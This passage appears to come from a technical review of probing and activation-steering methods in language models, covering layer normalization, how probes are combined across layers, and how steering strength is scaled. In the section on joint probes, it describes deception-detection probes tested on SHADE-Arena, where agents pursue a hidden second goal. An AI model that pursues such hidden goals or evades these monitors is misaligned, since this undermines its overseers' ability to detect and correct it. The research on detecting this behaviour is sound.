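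There is similar evidence for grammar. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on GPT-2's residual stream before and after layer normalization (LayerNorm). The probes reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between its words' activations. The only part of LayerNorm that makes a difference to such a probe is the division by each token's standard deviation. The learned shift cancels when the probe subtracts one word's vector from another's, and the probe's matrix can absorb the learned gains and the subtraction of the mean.

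At their best layers, the probes recovered 77.55% of the tree's connections before normalization and 77.41% after it. The two scores differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest layers, where the norms grow sharply. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the comparison as a test of dividing each token's activation by its norm. But they trained all probes with the same initial learning rate, and the unnormalized activations are much larger in the deepest layers than in other layers. So the gap there could come partly from training rather than from information in the norms. Multiplying each layer's raw activations by a single constant, so that their average norm matches that of the normalized activations, would distinguish the two explanations.

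### Averaging the outputs of several probes

A smooth accuracy curve makes choosing the best layer look more reliable than it is. Guo and colleagues tested six models on three datasets and selected the layer that best separated true from false statements. They did this five times for each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, using a different four fifths of the data each time. The selected layer varied in 14 of the 18 combinations, and for Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, all five selections were different layers. Averaging the logits of all layers gave a higher AUROC than the selected layer in all 18 combinations, by 0.55 to 5.15 percentage points.

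Hollinsworth and colleagues don't search for a best layer at all. They read six layers at fixed depths, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. Their test follows a practice from *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). After the model has acted, they append a question such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for, and then fill in the answer themselves. They take the probe's output once with the lying answer and once with the truthful one, and combine the layers as follows:

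$$\bar s=\frac{1}{\lvert\mathcal L\rvert}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\Big[\sigma\big(z_\ell^{\text{lie}}\big)-\sigma\big(z_\ell^{\text{truth}}\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Subtracting the second output removes anything in the conversation that raises both outputs equally. The set $\mathcal L$ contains the layers whose probe ended training with a loss below 0.6, a rule taken from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026). A probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so the rule drops only layers where the probe has learned almost nothing.

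The rule dropped no layers, because no layer in the final probes had a loss above 0.51. It could be misleading with unscaled activations. At the lowest learning rate, the linear probes had an average validation loss of 0.620, so a layer with very small activations might fail the cut-off only because its probe learned slowly.

Applying the logistic function $\sigma$ before averaging limits the influence of any one layer. Suppose three layers give one prompt logits of 1, 1 and 1, and another prompt logits of 8, −1 and −1. The average logit is higher for the second prompt (2 against 1), but the average probability is higher for the first (0.73 against 0.51). Averaging probabilities is safer if one layer's logits are inflated, but worse if the 8 is real evidence, because $\sigma$ maps logits of 8 and 16 to almost the same probability. It also doesn't correct for a layer whose logits are too small.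 If a heavy penalty shrinks a logit from 2 to 0.2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.55, and the layer has little effect on the average.

HalluTracer averages raw logits. Guo and colleagues argue that this is legitimate because logits are log-odds, which have no units, and because each probe takes standardized activations as input. They also tried averaging probabilities, and standardizing each layer's logits before averaging them. Neither method raised the AUROC by more than 0.18 points in any of the 18 cases. The logits of different layers probably have similar ranges already, because every probe has standardized inputs and the same penalty, so there is little for either method to correct.

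Learning a separate weight for each layer didn't help much either. Guo and colleagues computed the weights that best separate the two classes, given how the layers' logits vary together. The weighted sum had a mean AUROC of 89.62%, compared with 89.69% for the plain average. When they estimated the weights from a sixteenth of the training data, the weighted sum did worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 9.2 points. The layers' logits overlap so much that weighting them adds little, and a small sample isn't enough to estimate the weights well.

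### One probe for all layers

The alternative is to join the activations of all layers into one long vector and train a single probe on it. This brings the penalty problem back in a new form, since the layers now share one weight vector. Suppose two layers carry the same signal $x$, but the second layer's activation is $7.9x$. Among all weights that give the output $w_1x+7.9\,w_2x=x$, the ones with the smallest penalty are

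$$w_1=\frac{1}{1+7.9^2}\approx0.016,\qquad w_2=\frac{7.9}{1+7.9^2}\approx0.125 .$$

The first layer contributes 1.6% of the output and the second 98.4%, but each would contribute half if both layers had the same scale. Because of this difference in scale, someone who measured each layer's importance by its contribution to this probe would conclude that the concept is almost entirely in the second layer.

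Hollinsworth and colleagues built two joint probes that avoid this. EFC, which they adapted from a probe by the interpretability company Goodfire, divides each token's vector at each layer by its root mean square before joining the layers. The axial probe centres and rescales each layer, then uses a small transformer that takes all six layers and many tokens as input. They compared both with averages of single-layer probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an AI agent sometimes pursues a hidden second goal. For most of the larger models, all the probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.98 for both joint probes, 0.94 for an average of small neural networks and 0.89 for an average of linear probes.

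The number of parameters can't explain the joint probes' lead over the small networks, because the networks had 11 million parameters for Kimi K3 and the joint probes had 5.5 and 8.1 million. But the joint probes read all tokens of the last question and answer, while the others read a single token. Their advantage may come from the extra tokens rather than from reading the layers together. Restricting a joint probe to the same single token would test this.

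## Comparing layers by steering them

A probe can find a concept in a layer even if nothing later in the model uses it, so researchers often use steering to learn where the concept affects the output. They compute a direction for the concept at each layer, usually as a difference of means. Then, one layer at a time, they add that layer's direction to the residual stream and measure how much the behaviour changes. They take the layer with the largest change as the place where the concept acts.

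This comparison works only if the steering is equally strong at every layer. In the vision-language model described earlier, the stream had a norm of 47 at the first layer and 371 at the last. A vector of length 20 is 43% of the first norm and 5% of the second. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, adding it turns the stream by 23 degrees at the first layer but only 3 degrees at the last. Each block normalizes the stream before processing it, so the same vector changes the next block's input much more at the first layer, whatever concept it represents.

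### Four units of strength

Let $d_\ell$ be the difference of means at layer $\ell$, $\hat v_\ell$ the same vector rescaled to length 1, $r_\ell$ the average norm of the stream, and $\sigma_\ell$ the standard deviation of ordinary activations along $\hat v_\ell$. Researchers use at least four rules to set the length of the vector they add.

| Unit | Added vector | Same at every layer | Free to differ |
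|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | $\alpha\,d_\ell$ | multiple of the gap between the two class averages | length, share of the stream |
| Fraction of the residual norm | $c\,r_\ell\,\hat v_\ell$ | share of the stream | how unusual the new activation is |
| Multiple of the spread | $k\,\sigma_\ell\,\hat v_\ell$ | number of standard deviations along the direction | length, share of the stream |
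| Length from a reference layer | $\alpha\,\lVert d_{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\hat v_\ell$ | length | share of the stream, how unusual the new activation is |

Some researchers apply the raw coefficient to $\hat v_\ell$ instead of $d_\ell$. The steering vector then has the same length at every layer, as it does with a reference length. "A coefficient of 4" can therefore mean a vector of length 4 or one four times as long as $d_\ell$.

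The rules can give very different vector lengths. In an invented example, the first layer has a residual norm of 47, a gap of 4 between the class averages, and a spread of 2. The second layer has a norm of 371, a gap of 24, and a spread of 6. The table shows the length each rule gives at the second layer when it is set to add a vector of length 4 at the first.

| Unit | Setting | Length at the second layer | Share of the stream | Standard deviations |
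|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | $\alpha=1$ | 24 | 6.5% | 4 |
| Fraction of the residual norm | $c=8.5\%$ | 31.6 | 8.5% | 5.3 |
| Multiple of the spread | $k=2$ | 12 | 3.2% | 2 |
| Length from the first layer | 4 | 4 | 1.1% | 0.7 |

A vector with 8.5% of the stream's norm moves the activation by 2 standard deviations at the first layer and 5.3 at the second. Vectors of equal relative length can therefore make activations more unusual at one layer than at another. If the activation at the second layer lies far outside the range that occurred in training, later blocks may respond erratically, and the resulting change in behaviour would have little to do with the concept.

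No rule for setting the steering strength is fair for every purpose, because the vector affects different parts of the model in different ways. Its effect on the next block depends on its share of the stream, so adding a vector of the same length at every layer can favour early layers, where the stream has a smaller norm. But the skip connection also carries the vector to the final normalization step, where the stream has a norm of 371 wherever the vector was added. If later blocks don't change it, a vector of length 20 makes up 5% of the stream at that point, whether it was added at the first layer or the last. Setting the strength to 43% of the norm at every layer would instead add a length of 20 at the first layer and 158 at the last. This can favour late layers, because the vector added at the last layer would have almost eight times the direct effect on the output.

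The residual norm also depends on the choice of tokens. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength as a multiple of each steered token's own norm. In the earlier example of a massive activation, a setting of 10% would add a vector of length 500 to the first token and of length 5 to each of the others. Using 10% of the average norm would instead add a vector of length 10 to every token, twice the intended share for ordinary ones. Leaving the first token out of the average and the steering avoids both problems.

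In one experiment, scaling the steering coefficient by the norm lowered scores, but the steering had been trained with a fixed coefficient. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network to choose one direction from a large dictionary at each token, and added that direction with a coefficient fixed in advance. When they scaled the coefficient by each token's norm instead, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 55.65% to 41.39%, well below the 54.62% without steering. The score on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, fell from 49.75% to 45.00%. Cho and colleagues attribute the drops to the mismatch between training and testing. A fair test would train a second network with norm scaling from the start.

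### Strength as a multiple of the spread

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that the lengths of their raw directions varied more than a hundredfold across layers, which is more than the growth of the stream would usually produce. If the stream's norm grew eightfold, a hundredfold range in length would still leave at least a twelvefold range in relative strength. They therefore rescaled every direction to length 1 and multiplied it by $\sigma_\ell$, which they measured separately for each model and task.

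One study steered a band of middle layers in four chat models and compared how much risk each model took in gambling tasks with how willing to take risks it described itself as in questionnaires. Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of 40. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. Directions built from the model's own choices in the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 combinations.

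The unit could contribute to this contrast. Activations during a gambling task probably vary a lot along a direction built from choices in that task, and perhaps very little along one built from personality descriptions. The second direction would then have a small $\sigma$, and the vector added along it would be short. Raising the dose to eight times the standard one didn't help, which rules out a moderate shortfall in vector length as the explanation, but not a much larger one. Measuring the lengths of the added vectors would show whether the shortfall was that large.

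### An audit of concept steering

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) mainly compares model sizes rather than layers, but it has the same problem. The researchers steered Alibaba's Qwen3 models with directions for concepts such as Paris or Einstein. With a raw coefficient and a fixed layer, the effect on the probability of the first target token grew steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one. This trend doesn't establish that steering works better in larger models, because the raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size.

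They then made three corrections. They set the strength as a fraction of the norm, and chose the layer and strength for each model on some concepts before testing them on others. They also measured how much steering raised the probability of words related to the target concept (such as Paris) relative to words related to a control concept (such as Tokyo). Steering still had a significant effect in every model, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate trend remains possible.

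Wu and colleagues tested raw and normalized units, each with both a fixed and a selected layer and strength, and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations. All four used the stricter outcome, so the experiment shows only that changing the outcome was enough to remove the false trend. It doesn't quite support their conclusion that correcting any one of the three choices is enough. Testing normalized units with the original outcome would show whether changing the units also removes the trend.

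Their results for layers have a similar weakness. In the four models where they compared layers, the effect of a vector as long as the stream grew with depth and peaked in late layers. Every Qwen3 model up to 14 billion parameters also did best at about 80% of its depth, but that was the deepest of the three options (40%, 60% and 80%), so the true peak could be later. Part of the late peak may come from scaling the vector to the stream's length, because a vector that long has a very large direct effect on the output when it is added late, and the outcome was the probability of particular words.

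The effect also rose with strength up to a point and then fell, and the best strength differed between models. If the best strength also differs between layers, any single strength will be too weak for some layers and too strong for others. The choice of layer matters too. At two thirds of the depth and a strength equal to the norm, the share of concepts that passed all the controls jumped between 25% and 88% from one model size to the next. When the layer and strength were selected for each model, the share stayed between 71% and 100%.

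The audit also covered three findings that don't involve steering, in 17 models from five families:

| Finding | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Linear probes can recover a city's latitude and longitude | held in all 17 models |
| Neurons encode the size of numbers by responding steadily more or less as the number grows | neurons tuned to number size exist in every model, but many respond most to numbers in the middle of the range |
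| Separate sets of neurons serve English and Chinese | held for both languages in only 5 of 17 models |

Whether a language seemed to have its own neurons depended on how Wu and colleagues ranked the neurons. When they used activation times gradient, which estimates a neuron's effect, removing the top "Chinese" neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the top "English" neurons harmed English more than Chinese in only five. When they instead ranked neurons by the difference in activation size between the languages, each effect was significant in seven of the nine models they tested.

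### Layer profiles with matched vectors

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared layers using vectors of the same length. Their models judged whether behaviour in a given situation was taboo, normal or expected by choosing A, B or C. For each pair of labels, they computed a vector at each of four depths that pushes the model from one label towards the other, then rescaled the vectors to the length of the one at 75% depth. They then reassigned the letters, so that C, for example, no longer stood for "expected", and measured how far steering still favoured the old letter.

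| Depth | Effect on the old letter | Same, minus the effect on the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

(The effects are changes in the difference between two answer probabilities, averaged over four models.)

The vectors had equal lengths, so vector length can't explain the rise between 50% and 75%. Growth of the stream can't explain the rise either, because it would make a vector of fixed length weaker at later layers, but it could explain the drop at the end. If the stream grows by 8% per layer, four more layers in a 32-layer model would reduce the vector's share of the stream by about a quarter, and the effect fell by roughly the same amount. Repeating the comparison with each vector scaled to the same share of the stream would test this.

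The peak is real, but the model doesn't judge social norms there. At 75% of the depth, steering favoured the old letter far more than the label it was meant to promote. Anyone who had kept the letters fixed could have mistaken an effect on the letter C for an effect on the concept "expected".

Vector length was also a poor measure of how strongly a vector affects the output. Gao and colleagues split each direction into a part in the few dimensions that most influence the letters' scores, and a remainder. The first part had only 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect on the old letter, while the remainder kept 1.0%. If the proportions differ between layers, two vectors of equal length contain different amounts of the part that produces most of the effect.

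Raj provides a comparison with equal shares of the stream. He steered four chat models towards or away from seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To choose a layer for each behaviour, he tried raw coefficients of 1 and −1 at every layer, then coefficients up to 2 in either direction at nine layers around the best one. The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. Since the coefficients were raw, these choices could partly reflect vector length.

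In a separate experiment, Raj set every vector's norm to 20% of the residual norm and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the others. Averaged over the models, the change was about 0.036 at 42% of the depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths. This is decent evidence that middle layers respond more strongly in most of these models, although he used a different outcome to choose layers. A steady growth in norms would make the changes larger towards one end of the network, and it is hard to see how it could produce a sharp peak in the middle.

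A layer profile can also depend on the direction of steering. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered models between English and Chinese along a single axis per layer. Steering strength was measured in units of the average distance between the two languages along that axis, so the same setting gives vectors of equal length and opposite sign. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while steering from Chinese to English worked over a much broader range. Vector length can't explain this difference, since it was the same in both directions. Nor did the size of the disturbance cause the switch to Chinese. At layer 18, the steering vector made 99.4% of the output's characters Chinese, compared with only 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Because the two directions give different profiles, no single profile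 shows where the choice of language happens.

### A dip caused by normalization

Another approach is to let training find the best vector for each layer, including its length. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train only one steering vector at a time, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers to mathematics problems. Average accuracy over six tests was 24.8% without steering. When the model always chose its most likely next token, steering raised accuracy to between 36.5% and 43.9% for 26 of the 28 layers. Layers 23 and 24 reached only 31.4% and 33.4%, while the neighbouring layers 22 and 25 reached 37.1% and 40.8%.

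Layer 24's low score came from its vector passing through layer 25's input normalization, not from the layer's role, although the result looks like evidence that two late layers matter less for mathematics. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at several points between the MLP of layer 24 and that of layer 25. A vector added just after the normalization did about as well as one added at the end of layer 25.

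Sinii and colleagues describe the step as limiting the vector's effect, but weakening alone doesn't explain the low score. Although a long stream or small gains can weaken the vector in the next block's input, the skip connection still carries it past layer 25's blocks at full length. If almost none of it reached those blocks' inputs, the vector that works well at the end of layer 25 should work equally well one layer earlier. More likely, the step distorts the vector, for instance through very uneven gains, or makes a good vector harder to learn. Inserting layer 25's vector one layer earlier, without further training, would help distinguish these explanations.

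A high score can be misleading too. The last layer's vector raised accuracy to 38.7%, largely by making the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the improvement. The last layer is a good place to change the first word, and starting with "To" helps this model with mathematics.

### Comparing benefit with damage

Researchers can avoid choosing a unit of length by asking how much each layer can change the behaviour before steering damages the model. Let $G_\ell(\alpha)$ be the change in behaviour at layer $\ell$ and $C_\ell(\alpha)$ the loss of other abilities. The best result within a damage limit $\varepsilon$ is

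$$F_\ell(\varepsilon)=\max_{\alpha:\;C_\ell(\alpha)\le\varepsilon}G_\ell(\alpha).$$

If the vector at one layer is ten times longer, the same effects occur at a tenth of the coefficient, and $F_\ell$ stays the same. But the range of coefficients must be wide enough for every layer, because a limit of 2 could be more than enough at one layer and far too low at another.

Raj calculated such limits, but only after choosing a layer by its effect on behaviour, so his results don't compare layers. They do show how much the allowed damage matters. He measured damage as lost accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, for 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. When he allowed a loss of one percentage point, 32 combinations couldn't be steered at all without exceeding it, and only 9 of the other 24 both changed the behaviour and stayed within the allowed loss on new questions.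 When he allowed three points, 40 of the 55 combinations that could be steered did both, and at five points, 43 of 56 did. Some of the failures may be due to sampling error, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the allowed loss.

A quicker alternative is to match vectors by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. Raj used this to test whether his directions did more than disturb the model. He scaled random vectors until they changed the probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real directions did. In every model, the random vectors moved the target behaviour by an average of at most 0.014, compared with 0.081 to 0.168 for the real directions. Layers could be compared in the same way, by setting the coefficient at each layer so that steering changes these probabilities equally.

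The results of both methods depend on which abilities are tested. With the three-point limit in place, accuracy still fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, which the limit didn't cover. Prediction error on Wikipedia text also rose, and the rise had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the vector's share of the residual norm. Relative length is therefore a useful rough guide to damage, but a layer that looks safe to steer on one set of tests may look much worse on another.
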